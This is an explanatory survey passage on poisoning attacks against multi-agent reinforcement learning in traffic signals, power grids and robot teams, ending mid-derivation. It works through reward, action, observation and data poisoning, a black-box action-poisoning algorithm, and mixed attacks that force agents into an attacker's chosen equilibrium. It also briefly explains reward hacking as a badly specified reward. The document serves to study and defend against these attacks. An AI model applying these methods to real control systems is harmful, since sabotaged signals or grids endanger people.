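# Attacks on multi-agent reinforcement learning in safety-relevant systems

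## What is multi-agent reinforcement learning, and where can an attacker interfere?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several such programs act in one environment, and each program's reward depends on what the others do. Researchers have developed MARL for traffic signals, voltage control in electricity grids, vehicles, and teams of robots and drones. A failure in any of these can hurt people or interrupt a service, which also makes them plausible targets for sabotage. The programs get information about the world only through the readings and rewards they receive, so anyone who can alter those can influence what the programs do.

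### The learning loop

A program that controls the traffic signal where a main road crosses a side street is an example of an agent. The state is the number of cars waiting on each approach and which approach has green. Every few seconds, the agent reads as much of the state as the detectors cover, and this reading is its observation. It then picks an action, either green for the main road or green for the side street. Cars move, a new state follows, and the environment returns a reward, such as a score between 0 and 1 that rises as fewer cars stand still.

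A policy is the rule that links states to actions. "Give green to the longer queue" is one. A single reward is a poor test of a policy, because a switch that clears the side street now may jam the main road a minute later. Learning algorithms therefore work with value, the total reward that an agent can expect from a state onwards if it keeps to its policy. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of attacks and defences, give the usual recursive form, the Bellman equation:

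$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $R(s,a)$ the immediate reward, $s'$ the next state, and $\gamma$ a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 0.8 that arrives one step later adds 0.72. Many algorithms estimate such values from the rewards they receive and then choose the actions with the highest estimates more often. The value of each state affects the values of the states that lead to it, so one false reward can distort the estimates for many earlier states as well.

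### From one signal to two

With a second signal one block to the east, cars that the western signal (West) releases soon reach the eastern one (East), so West's action changes East's next state and reward. The standard model for this is the Markov game. The attack theorems in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) use a version in which $m$ agents play a series of episodes of $H$ steps each. At every step, all agents see the state $s$ and choose their actions at the same time. Their joint action $\boldsymbol{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_m)$ determines the average reward $R_i(s,\boldsymbol{a})$ of each agent $i$ and the probability $P(s'|s,\boldsymbol{a})$ of each next state. The reward functions may differ in any way, so the agents can be partners or rivals. The number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents, from 4 for two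 signals with two choices each to 1,024 for ten such signals.

Other studies modify the model. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give all agents one shared reward, but each agent acts only on its own history of observations and actions. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add a safety cost, a separate total of violations that must stay below a limit for every agent.

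Learning is also harder when several agents learn at once. If West and East each learn independently, the environment seems to change, because the same action in the same state brings a different result next week, after the neighbour has changed its policy. *SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023), a survey of attacks on MARL, describes this as non-stationarity and notes that independent learning often works in practice anyway. A common alternative is to train all agents together on one system and let each run its own policy afterwards.

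With a neighbour in play, no policy is best on its own account. Suppose the two signals face a single choice with these rewards, West's first:

| | East: green for main road | East: green for side street |
|---|---|---|
| **West: green for main road** | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.3 |
| **West: green for side street** | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 |

A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most while the others keep to theirs. Writing $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except agent $i$:

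$$\mu^{\dagger}(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i} V_i^{\pi_i \times \pi_{-i}}(s)$$

If East favours the main road, West's best response is to do the same, for 0.8 instead of 0.3.

In a Nash equilibrium every agent plays a best response to the others, so that nobody gains by deviating alone. Liu and Lai express this as a gap of zero between what the best response would earn, $V_i^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}$, and what the agent earns now:

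$$\max_{i}\left(V_i^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}(s) - V_i^{\pi}(s)\right) = 0$$

The signals are in a Nash equilibrium when both choose the main road, and also when both choose the side street. In the second case, each signal receives a reward of 0.5 when it could receive 0.8, but switching alone would reduce its reward to 0.2.

A Nash equilibrium requires the agents to randomise independently, if they randomise at all. A coarse correlated equilibrium drops that requirement and lets a shared random signal coordinate them. The condition is that no agent would do better by ignoring the shared signal and committing in advance to some policy $\pi_i'$ of its own:

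$$V_i^{\pi}(s) \ge V_i^{\pi_i' \times \pi_{-i}}(s) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every } \pi_i'$$

A common clock could put both signals on the main road half the time and both on the side street the other half. Each signal would then earn 0.65 on average. West would earn 0.5 if it always chose the main road and 0.4 if it always chose the side street, so it has no reason to opt out. Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, but not vice versa, so an attacker who wants to force one particular joint policy has to account for the larger set of coarse correlated equilibria.

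Regret measures how well an agent has learned. It is the reward lost, over $K$ episodes, against the best fixed policy in hindsight:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i = \max_{\pi_i'} \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[V_i^{\pi_i' \times \pi_{-i}^k}(s_1^k) - V_i^{\pi^k}(s_1^k)\right]$$

where $\pi^k$ is the joint policy in episode $k$ and $s_1^k$ the state in which that episode starts. Suppose East favours the main road in 100 one-step episodes, while West picks the side street in the first ten and the main road from then on. West collects 75; the main road throughout would have brought 80; its regret is 5. If West makes no further mistakes, regret is still 5 after 1,000 episodes, or 0.005 per episode. Regret of this kind is sublinear: it grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average falls towards zero. The formula holds East's choices fixed, although a real neighbour might have reacted to a different West.

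### Round the loop with an attacker

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, divide each pass through the agent-environment loop into four exchanges (state, observation, action and reward) and consider attacks on each one. An attacker has more places to interfere when a system has several agents or uses stored data.

The crudest way to interfere is to change the environment itself. For example, an attacker could park a van across the exit of the main road. The detectors would report the resulting queue correctly, but the policy may never have encountered such a jam. McMahan and colleagues point out that changing the state also affects the observation, the reward and the next state.

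An observation attack changes an agent's sensor readings without changing the environment. For example, if an agent controlling a traffic signal receives a count of three cars when twelve are waiting, its policy works normally but gives green to the wrong approach. Studies usually limit the size of the change. Zhu and colleagues cap it at a fixed amount per reading so that it resembles sensor error.

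Coordinating signals may also send each other messages, such as a warning from West that twenty cars are coming. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, treat altering a message in transit and injecting a new one as separate attacks. In their earlier survey, they explain that injection is easier because the attacker need not intercept anything, but an altered message arrives from a sender that the receiver trusts.

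In action poisoning, the attacker changes the agent's command before it reaches the equipment. For example, the agent chooses the side street, but the equipment receives "main road" and traffic responds to that command. A learner that is unaware of the swap, as Liu and Lai assume, credits the result to the action it chose. Reward poisoning happens at the end of the loop, where the attacker changes the reward, so the environment produces 0.8 but the learner receives 0.1. Nothing on the road changes at that moment. A mixed attack combines action and reward poisoning.

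Many systems also learn from stored records, which an attacker can corrupt. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes this data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the learned parameters directly. It treats data poisoning as the more realistic threat because the attacker needs to influence only the data.

Finally, the attacker may control an agent. If East is compromised, it can harm West through ordinary actions, by sending cars at the worst times. An outsider can get a similar effect by adding its own agent, if the environment is open to newcomers. In their 2023 survey, Standen and colleagues call this the most feasible of the routes they cover, because the attacker only needs to be able to act in the environment. They also call it the hardest to carry out well and the least effective.

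An attacker's goal is separate from its point of entry. McMahan and colleagues express the goal as a reward function. A saboteur's reward equals the victim's loss. A haulage firm that wants a traffic signal to stay green on the main road has a target policy, and receives a point each time the signal's action matches that policy.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system, and the labels for this knowledge are used inconsistently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "grey-box" for an attacker with partial knowledge of the system, for example its architecture but not its parameters. Liu and Lai's grey-box attacker starts with only a target policy and has no prior information about the environment or the learning algorithms. That is close to a black-box attacker by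 the institute's definitions.

### Learners and frozen policies

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by stage. During training, an attacker may control data, parameters or code. Once the system is in use, the attacker manipulates its inputs. Backdoor attacks involve both stages, because the attacker plants a response to a trigger during training and presents the trigger later. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), a paper on language models that learn from human preferences, divides the reinforcement learning literature in a similar way. It describes reward, action and environment poisoning as ways to mislead learning, and altered observations as a way to induce harmful actions at decision time.

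The division is not perfectly clean, because most points of interference work at both stages with different effects.

| Attacker alters | While the signals are learning | Once their policies are frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | They learn to suit conditions that may not last | They meet states that they handle badly |
| Observation or message | Wrong action now, and a false record of which situation led to which reward | Wrong action now |
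| Action | They credit results to the wrong action | The road gets the wrong command, the policy stays intact |
| Reward | They learn wrong values | No change in behaviour |
| Stored training data | They learn a wrong policy | No change until somebody retrains them |
| An agent | The neighbour adapts to a saboteur | The neighbour cannot adapt |

Tampering with reward, unlike the other kinds of interference, changes an agent's behavior only while the agent is still learning. In McMahan and colleagues' notation, a frozen policy maps observations to actions and does not take reward as an input, so changing West's reward from 0.8 to 0.1 after its policy is frozen does not affect what West does. The same change can affect West if it is still learning by averaging the rewards for each action. For example, say West has received 20 true rewards of 0.8 for the main road, and its estimate for the side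 street is 0.3. If an attacker now replaces every main-road reward with 0.1, the main road's average falls below 0.3 at the 51st false reward, and West switches to the side street.

There are a few exceptions. Some designers feed past rewards into the policy as an input, and false rewards in a log do damage when an operator next retrains on it. Operators may also monitor rewards for signs of trouble (Zhu and colleagues cite work that detects attacks this way), so forged rewards could hide an attack on something else. An online learner keeps updating while in use, so training and use happen at the same time. Liu and Lai's theorems apply to this setting, and Standen and colleagues warn in the survey that training during use gives an adversary a chance to poison what the system learns.

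### Tampering is not reward hacking

A learner can learn the wrong behavior from its reward even without an attacker. Suppose the designers of West count a car as waiting only when it stands completely still. A policy that flips between red and green every few seconds would keep the cars creeping forward and score well without shortening anyone's journey. This is reward hacking, in which the system exploits a badly specified reward. West receives the reward exactly as the environment produced it, and the fault lies in what the designers chose to measure.

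Reward poisoning can occur even when the reward is specified perfectly, because the attacker changes the reward value on its way to the learner. Designers address reward hacking by choosing a better measure and reward poisoning by securing the data link, and neither fix solves the other problem. Vassilev and colleagues make a similar distinction by excluding from their taxonomy design flaws that cause failures without an adversary.

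### Four premises

The case for studying attacks on several agents as a separate subject rests on four premises. The introduction to Liu and Lai's paper outlines this case, and later work has added the details.

1. Reinforcement learning is entering safety-relevant uses. Liu and Lai list autonomous driving, traffic signal control and cooperative robotics among the applications, next to economic policy-making and video games. Zhu and colleagues name path planning for robot and drone swarms, voltage control in power grids and large-scale traffic signal control, and describe MARL as increasingly deployed in real cooperative systems.

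2. Attackers can manipulate it. Liu and Lai point to a run of papers on single agents in which false rewards or changed actions redirect the learner. Wu and colleagues count five targets for which researchers have built attacks: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies.

3. Results for one agent do not settle the case of several. Liu and Lai present this mainly as a gap in the literature, with many studies of single agents and few of groups. Zhu and colleagues make the stronger claim that attacks on the safety of a single agent may transfer poorly, because the other agents respond and can offset the damage. Company can also make things worse, since the harm from two compromised agents together may exceed the sum of what each would do alone. Li and colleagues add evidence from more than 82,000 experiments on simulated robot hands, drones, traffic signals and voltage control,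 in which policies that withstood disturbed actions across all agents could still fail when a single agent received disturbed observations.

4. Defences require knowledge of attacks. For Liu and Lai, understanding what attacks do is the first step towards trustworthy systems. Standen and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that effective attacks expose the risks of communication between agents and so allow new mitigations, and Zhu and colleagues defend the all-knowing attacker on similar grounds, as an auditing tool that finds weaknesses which milder tests miss.

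## How can false rewards or changed actions mislead a single learner?

A good learner soon stops trying actions that look bad, and attacks on a single learner exploit this. If an attacker makes the best action look bad, the learner chooses it less and less often, and the attacker has to interfere only when the learner does choose it.

### What an attack costs against a good learner

Suppose a learner chooses between two actions for 1,000,000 rounds. The good action gives a reward of 0.8, and the action that the attacker wants gives 0.3. Whenever the learner chooses the good action, the attacker cuts the reward to 0.2. The learner now receives 0.1 more for the action that the attacker wants than for the good action.

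Each choice of the good action adds 0.1 to the learner's regret in the altered problem. If the algorithm keeps that regret to at most 1,000, the number $N$ of such choices satisfies

$$0.1\,N \le 1{,}000 \quad\Rightarrow\quad N \le 10{,}000$$

The attacker changes the reward by 0.6 each time, so the total change is at most 6,000. The learner takes the action with a reward of 0.3 in at least 990,000 rounds and so loses at least 495,000 in true reward.

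The attacker can lower this limit by reducing the reported reward further. If the attacker reports 0 instead of 0.2, the gap grows to 0.3, the learner can choose the good action at most 3,333 times, and the total change is at most about 2,667. The good action's maximum share of rounds also falls as the number of rounds grows. Many algorithms have regret that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so regret would be 10,000 after 100,000,000 rounds. With a reported reward of 0.2, the good action would then take up at most 0.1% of the rounds, down from 1%.

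A bad learner takes a larger total change in rewards to attack. One that picks actions at random would choose the good action about 500,000 times, so the attacker would change its rewards by a total of about 300,000 and still not get the target policy. The calculation also assumes that the learner treats its rewards as accurate, which learners built to withstand corruption do not do.

The attacker keeps the total change to rewards small by leaving the target action's reward alone. Raising that reward from 0.3 to 0.9 would create the same gap of 0.1, but the attacker would have to add 0.6 in at least 990,000 rounds, or at least 594,000 in total.

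### Changing actions without inside knowledge

An attacker who can change only actions has less control, because the environment still produces the reward. With the two actions above, the attack fails because the worst replacement for the good action is the target itself, which makes both appear to yield 0.3. If a third action yields 0.1, the attacker can substitute it for the good action, which then appears to yield 0.1 as well. The target now appears better than either alternative by 0.2, so a learner with a regret of 1,000 chooses other actions at most 5,000 times.

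Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, extend this idea to episodes of $H$ steps. Let $Q_h^{\dagger}(s,a)$ be the total reward that an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ and follows the target policy afterwards, and let $V_h^{\dagger}(s)$ be the value of following the target policy from the start. The attack needs a positive gap between the target and the worst available action, in every state and at every step:

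$$\Delta_{\min} = \min_{h,s}\left(V_h^{\dagger}(s) - \min_a Q_h^{\dagger}(s,a)\right) > 0$$

An attacker who knows the environment can replace every non-target action with the worst one. The expected number of replacements is then at most the learner's regret divided by $\Delta_{\min}$, which generalizes the calculation above.

The black-box attacker knows neither the environment nor the learning algorithm, so it has to find the worst action by experiment.

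1. It reads the current state and the action that the agent has chosen. Once the environment has responded, it also reads the reward and the next state.
2. If the chosen action matches the target policy, it passes the action on unchanged.
3. If not, it substitutes the target action with probability $1-1/H$. With probability $1/H$ it sends the non-target action that has the lowest lower confidence bound, a cautious low estimate of the action's value.
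4. At the end of the episode, it updates its estimates for the actions that the environment actually received.

In step 3, the attacker usually sends the target action even though it wants the agent's choice to look bad, because it also has to learn how much reward the target policy earns. For that it needs episodes that follow the policy. With ten steps per episode, even an agent that never chose a target action would produce a full target episode about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). The attacker then reweights the observed rewards to correct for its own random substitutions.

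The lower confidence bound is the estimated value minus a margin that shrinks as the attacker gathers data:

$$L_h(s,a) = \hat{Q}_h^{\dagger}(s,a) - \left(e(H-h)+1\right)\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2SAT/p)}{N_h(s,a)}}$$

Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $T$ is the total number of steps, $p$ sets the permitted probability of failure, and $N_h(s,a)$ is the number of times the environment has received action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. An action with few trials has a wide margin and a low bound, so the attacker tries it. If the action turns out to be mediocre, its bound rises and the attacker tries another.

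With probability at least $1-4p$, Liu and Lai show that neither the number of changed actions nor the number of departures from the target exceeds the sum of two terms:

$$\frac{H}{\Delta_{\min}}\left(B + 2H^2\sqrt{B\,\log\tfrac{1}{p}}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{307\,H^4 A S}{\Delta_{\min}^2}\,\log\frac{2SAT}{p}$$

where $B$ is an upper limit on the learner's regret over the $T$ steps. The first term is roughly $H$ times the cost for the attacker who knows the environment. The second is the price of finding the worst actions, and it grows only with the logarithm of $T$. The theorem asks more of the learner than the earlier calculation did. Because the attacker changes its substitutions over time, the environment appears to drift, and the learner must have low regret against a best policy that may change from episode to episode.

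The bound establishes how the cost grows, but it is a very loose estimate of the cost's size. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps per episode, a billion episodes, a gap of 0.1 and $p = 0.01$, the second term alone is about $5 \times 10^{11}$, some fifty times the number of steps in the whole run. Liu and Lai simulated a problem with these dimensions, a ring of ten positions with five possible moves, and the attacker did far better than the bound suggests. Against three learning algorithms, cost and loss grew with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the black-box attack performed almost as well as a version with full knowledge of the environment. The theory covers only problems with finitely many states and actions.

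### Where one kind of tampering is not enough

The example with false rewards had a single choice, with no effect on later states. When actions also determine the next state, a false reward may be too weak to mislead the learner. Rangi, Xu and colleagues prove this in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using a problem with two states and two actions. "Stay" keeps the agent in its current state, and "switch" moves it to the other one.

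| | Reward for staying | Reward for switching |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | 0.25 | 1 |
| **State 2** | 0.6 | 1 |

An episode has two steps and starts in state 1. The attacker wants the agent to always stay, which earns 0.25 per step, for a total of 0.5. The agent could instead switch to state 2 in the first step and stay there in the second.

An attacker who changes only rewards, and must keep them between 0 and 1, can reduce the reward of 1 for switching states to 0. It cannot reduce the 0.6 that follows, because the target policy prescribes staying in state 2, and Rangi and colleagues bar the attacker from altering target actions. Without that rule, the total manipulation could grow in proportion to time, as it did when the attacker raised the target's reward from 0.3 to 0.9. With the rule, the rival plan still earns at least 0.6, so the learner has good reason to prefer it.

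Changing only actions does no better. The attacker can turn "switch" into "stay", but the agent then remains in state 1 and collects 0.25 twice, for the same total of 0.5 that the target policy earns. The example also violates Liu and Lai's condition, since no action in state 1 is worse than the target.

A mixed attack breaks the tie. The attacker turns "switch" into "stay" and also reports a reward of 0, so the rival plan appears to earn 0.25, compared with 0.5 for the target. Rangi and colleagues prove that this attack works for any target policy whose actions have positive average rewards, and against any learner whose regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is now the number of episodes. The attacker needs no knowledge of the environment, and the total tampering required also grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. No attack can guarantee success with tampering that grows more slowly, because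 at least one corruption-tolerant learner can withstand smaller amounts. Later work applies mixed attacks to several learners at once.

Reward poisoning alone is enough if the attacker can send values outside the normal range. A false reward of −0.2 for switching would lower the rival plan's value to 0.4. In this unbounded setting, Rangi and colleagues give a black-box attack that again requires total tampering of roughly $\sqrt{T}$. Rejecting rewards below 0 or above 1 would therefore protect some policies from an attacker who controls only the reward signal, but not from one who also controls the actions.

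### Which problems can an attacker poison cheaply?

One counterexample does not show how common such problems are. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for individual problems, but only for attacks on rewards. The test applies to linear Markov decision processes, which are single-agent problems where a feature vector $\phi(s,a)$ of $d$ numbers describes each pair of state and action. The average reward is a weighted sum of these features, $\phi(s,a)^{\top}\theta_h$, and the transition probabilities are also linear in them.

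They call a problem attackable for a target policy $\pi^{\dagger}$ if, against any learner with sublinear regret, some attack with sublinear total cost makes the learner follow $\pi^{\dagger}$ in all but a vanishing share of episodes. The test looks for false reward weights $\theta^{\dagger}$ that give the target the largest possible lead $\epsilon$:

$$\epsilon^{*} = \max_{\epsilon,\,\theta^{\dagger}} \epsilon \quad \text{subject to}$$

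$$Q_{\theta^{\dagger}}(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s)) \ge Q_{\theta^{\dagger}}(s,a) + \epsilon$$

$$\phi(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s))^{\top}\theta_h^{\dagger} = \phi(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s))^{\top}\theta_h$$

$$\|\theta_h^{\dagger}\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}$$

The first two conditions apply in every state that the target policy visits, and the first covers every action $a$ other than the target's. The problem is attackable if and only if $\epsilon^{*} > 0$. This means the attacker must be able to make the target action strictly the best choice in every state the target policy visits, without changing that action's reward or exceeding a limit on the size of the false rewards. In the two-state example, $\epsilon^{*}$ is 0.5 for the target minus 0.6 for the rival, or −0.1.

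Features matter because they can link the rewards of different actions. In the earlier example, the good action has a reward of 0.8 and the target action has a reward of 0.3. If each action has its own feature, the attacker can lower the good action's reward without changing the target's, so $\epsilon^{*}$ is positive. Suppose instead that the actions share a single feature, with value 0.8 for the good action and 0.3 for the target, and that its true weight is 1. Keeping the target's reward at 0.3 fixes the weight at 1, so the good action's reward stays at 0.8. In this case $\epsilon^{*}$ is −0.5, and a learner that relies on this feature resists small-scale poisoning without any special defence.

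That resistance depends on the learner as well as the problem. To prove that a problem with negative $\epsilon^{*}$ is not attackable, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues need only one learner that no attack can force with small total changes to the rewards. They use a standard algorithm that exploits the linear structure. The original attack would still work on a learner that ignored the shared feature and kept a separate average for each action.

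They also tried the test on four standard simulated tasks. Three of these have no ready-made linear form, so the researchers first trained a neural network to find suitable features. They did the same for the fourth, a small grid world. The attacker's goals included making a running robot go backwards and holding a pendulum out sideways. When the test predicted success, the victim behaved as the attacker intended in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. When it predicted failure, the attack failed in 88% to 93% of cases.

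These predictions are good, but they concern the learned features more than the physical task. Different training runs on the same task produced both attackable and robust versions, and the paper offers no guarantee for the original non-linear environment. The test is also less reliable when $\epsilon^{*}$ is close to zero. In synthetic problems with $\epsilon^{*}$ within 0.1 of zero, strong noise in the reward weights reduced its accuracy to 60%, and even slight errors in the features often reversed the result. An engineer could treat a clearly negative value as some evidence of safety if the features are accurate, but should not rely on a value near zero.

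### Poisoning deep learners

Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to represent policies or values, often in environments with continuous states and actions. The bounds for finite problems do not carry over, so the evidence is mostly experimental. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) tested attacks on eight simulated tasks. Four had discrete actions (CartPole, LunarLander, MountainCar and Acrobot) and four involved continuous control of a body (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer). The victims used two variants of deep Q-learning for the discrete tasks and DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO for the continuous ones.

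The attacker sees each state, action and reward, but doesn't know the learner's algorithm or how the environment works. It aims only to make the learner perform badly. It draws a random policy and uses one of two methods. In "action evasion", it penalises the learner for actions close to those of the random policy, in the hope that some of them are essential. For example, in a maze with one correct turn, a learner that avoids that turn never gets out. In "action inducing", it penalises all actions except those close to the random policy, so that the learner imitates random behaviour. Both methods rely on the mechanism described at the start of this section, in which the learner soon avoids the penalised actions and the attacker can stop intervening.

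In the main experiments, the attacker could corrupt between 0.5% and 20% of training steps. Xu and colleagues report detailed results for Hopper, a one-legged robot that earns reward by moving forward, and these include a smaller budget of 0.1%. The scores below are for action evasion. Each is the score of the best policy the learner found at any point in training, averaged over ten runs.

| Share of steps corrupted | SAC | TD3 |
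|---|---|---|
| None | 3,496 | 3,502 |
| 0.1% | 3,463 | 3,443 |
| 0.5% | 3,335 | 2,845 |
| 1% | 2,220 | 159 |
| 2% | 55 | 23 |

At 2%, or 12,000 of 600,000 steps, both learners lose more than 98% of their performance. At 0.1% they lose almost nothing.

The attacker's choice of steps matters as much as their number. Reversing the sign of the reward did less damage than the targeted methods. With a budget of 1%, it left TD3 at 3,157 and SAC at 3,521, because the attacker uses up its budget on actions that the learner will keep taking anyway. The two targeted methods also failed in some cases, for example against one of the deep Q-learning variants on LunarLander, and which one worked better varied with the task and the algorithm.

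The attacks changed only a small share of steps, but the individual changes were large. In Hopper, each penalty was 25, while the gap between the best and worst possible policies averages only about 4 per step. Across the eight tasks, the penalties were roughly three to seven times the corresponding average gap. Xu and colleagues chose sizes above this gap because smaller changes might not affect learning under any attack, although they note that an attacker could use smaller changes on more steps. These experiments are closer to what Rangi and colleagues call the unbounded case, and a monitor that knew the normal range of rewards might catch many of the false ones. The results show that deep learners are easy to ruin when nobody checks the reward signal, but they are weaker evidence about attackers who must stay within plausible values.

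These attacks also cannot lead the learner to a policy the attacker chooses. Xu and Singh (2023) present an attack that can in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It too works without knowledge of the environment or the algorithm. They report that, with limited budgets, it led current deep learners to various target policies in popular benchmark environments.

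## What changes when several agents learn together?

An attacker who faces a single learner has to make the target policy look like the best one. When several agents learn together, they settle into an equilibrium, and a game can have more than one, so they may learn one that the attacker does not want. Changing one agent's action can also change every agent's reward, so a change that misleads one agent may encourage another.

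### An attacker between the agents and the environment

Liu and Lai place one attacker between all $m$ agents and the environment. The attacker sees every state, action and reward. At step $h$ of episode $k$, agent $i$ chooses the action $a_{i,h}^k$, and the attacker may replace it with $\tilde{a}_{i,h}^k$. The environment responds to the actions it receives. The attacker may then change each agent's reward from $r_{i,h}^k$ to $\tilde{r}_{i,h}^k$. The agents do not know the attacker exists.

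The attack cost over $K$ episodes is the number of changed actions plus the total size of the reward changes:

$$\mathrm{Cost} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\mathbb{1}\left[\tilde{a}_{i,h}^k \neq a_{i,h}^k\right] + \left|\tilde{r}_{i,h}^k - r_{i,h}^k\right|\right)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ stands for 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The attack loss counts how often the agents choose something other than the target policy $\pi^{\dagger}$:

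$$\mathrm{Loss} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\left[a_{i,h}^k \neq \pi_{i,h}^{\dagger}(s_h^k)\right]$$

Suppose West, one of the two traffic signals from the earlier example, chooses the main road when the target is the side street. The attacker replaces the action and cuts West's reward from 0.5 to 0.1. The cost rises by 1.4 and the loss by 1.

Liu and Lai call an attack "successful" if its loss is sublinear in the total number of steps $T = KH$, and "efficient and successful" if its cost is also sublinear. Under such an attack, the agents end up following the target almost all the time, and the attacker rarely has to interfere.

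### Why the target must be the only equilibrium

An attacker who wants both signals to favour the side street may still have to intervene, even though this outcome is already a Nash equilibrium. The signals may well learn their other equilibrium, in which both favour the main road, and the loss would then grow by 2 in every round.

Liu and Lai therefore require the target to be the only Nash equilibrium in the game the agents experience. Many learning algorithms guarantee only that the agents get near some coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a looser type. Liu and Lai therefore also require that no policy that avoids the target altogether comes close to being one.

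The attacker can meet both requirements by making each agent's target action dominant, which means that it pays more than any alternative whatever the other agents do. With the two signals, it is enough to cut both rewards for main road and main road from 0.8 to 0.2:

| | East: green for main road | East: green for side street |
|---|---|---|
| **West: green for main road** | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.3 |
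| **West: green for side street** | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 |

When East chooses the main road, West now earns 0.3 by choosing the side street. When East chooses the side street, West earns 0.5 by doing the same. West would earn only 0.2 on the main road in either case, and the same holds for East. A shared clock can no longer keep the signals on the main road even part of the time, because each signal would earn more by ignoring the clock and always choosing the side street. The attacker's cost is 1.2 whenever both signals choose the main road, and zero once both have switched to the side street.

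### Where a single method fails

This attack changed only rewards, and it worked because the game had one step and the target reward was not too low. Liu and Lai use two small games to show that an attacker who changes only actions, or only rewards, can fail even with full knowledge of the environment. In the first game, two agents each choose one action per round and always receive the same reward.

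| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.1 |

The attacker wants both agents to defect. If the attack works, they will defect in almost every round, so the attacker has to leave those rounds alone to keep its total tampering sublinear in the number of rounds. Mutual defection therefore earns a reward of 0.1, the lowest in the table. When an agent cooperates, an attacker who can change only actions can at most replace the agents' actions with mutual defection, which lowers the reward to 0.1. Every choice then earns the same reward, so the agents have no reason to prefer defecting.

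The attacker could instead make mutual defection look better than it is. If it changed both agents' actions from defection to cooperation in one round out of ten, defecting would appear to give an average reward of $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.19$. But it would have to keep doing this for as long as the agents learn, which would take about 200,000 changed actions in 1,000,000 rounds and about 2,000,000 in 10,000,000 rounds.

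The attacker could solve this problem with false rewards, by reporting 0 to any agent that cooperates. False rewards are not enough in the second game, which has two steps and again gives both agents the same reward.

| | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1 (first step)** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **State 2 (second step)** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **State 3 (second step)** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

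Mutual defection in state 1 leads to state 2 with probability 0.9 and to state 3 with probability 0.1. Any other pair of actions reverses these probabilities. The target is to defect in every state, which is worth

$$0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.38$$

Now suppose agent 1 cooperates at the first step and both agents defect at the second. The attacker can report an immediate reward of 0, but the agents then reach state 3 more often, where following the target pays well. The deviation is worth

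$$0 + 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$$

To remove this advantage without changing the second step, the attacker would have to raise the first-step reward for mutual defection from 0.2 to at least 0.64 in almost every episode. If the attacker also shifted the second-step rewards by 0.1 each, the first-step reward would still have to rise to 0.48. In both cases, the total change to the rewards grows in proportion to the number of episodes. An attack that changes only actions also fails here, because no joint action in state 1 or state 2 is worse than mutual defection.

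These proofs cover attackers whose interference depends only on the current step, state and actions. The result on rewards also assumes the attacker must keep average rewards between 0 and 1. Without that limit, false rewards alone would be enough, as in the single-agent case.

The agents have identical rewards throughout both examples, so neither example depends on a conflict between them. The attacker faces the same obstacle that Rangi and colleagues found for a single learner. The target policy itself yields low rewards, and deviating from it leads to later rewards that outweigh any penalty the attacker can impose.

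### The mixed attack

An attacker who controls both actions and rewards can overcome these obstacles. Liu and Lai's mixed attack treats each agent separately:

1. If the agent chooses its target action, the attacker changes nothing.
2. If the agent chooses anything else, the attacker sends the target action to the environment and reports a reward of 0 to that agent.

The environment now always receives the target joint action. The value that agent $i$ sees for a joint action $\boldsymbol{a}$ in state $s$ becomes

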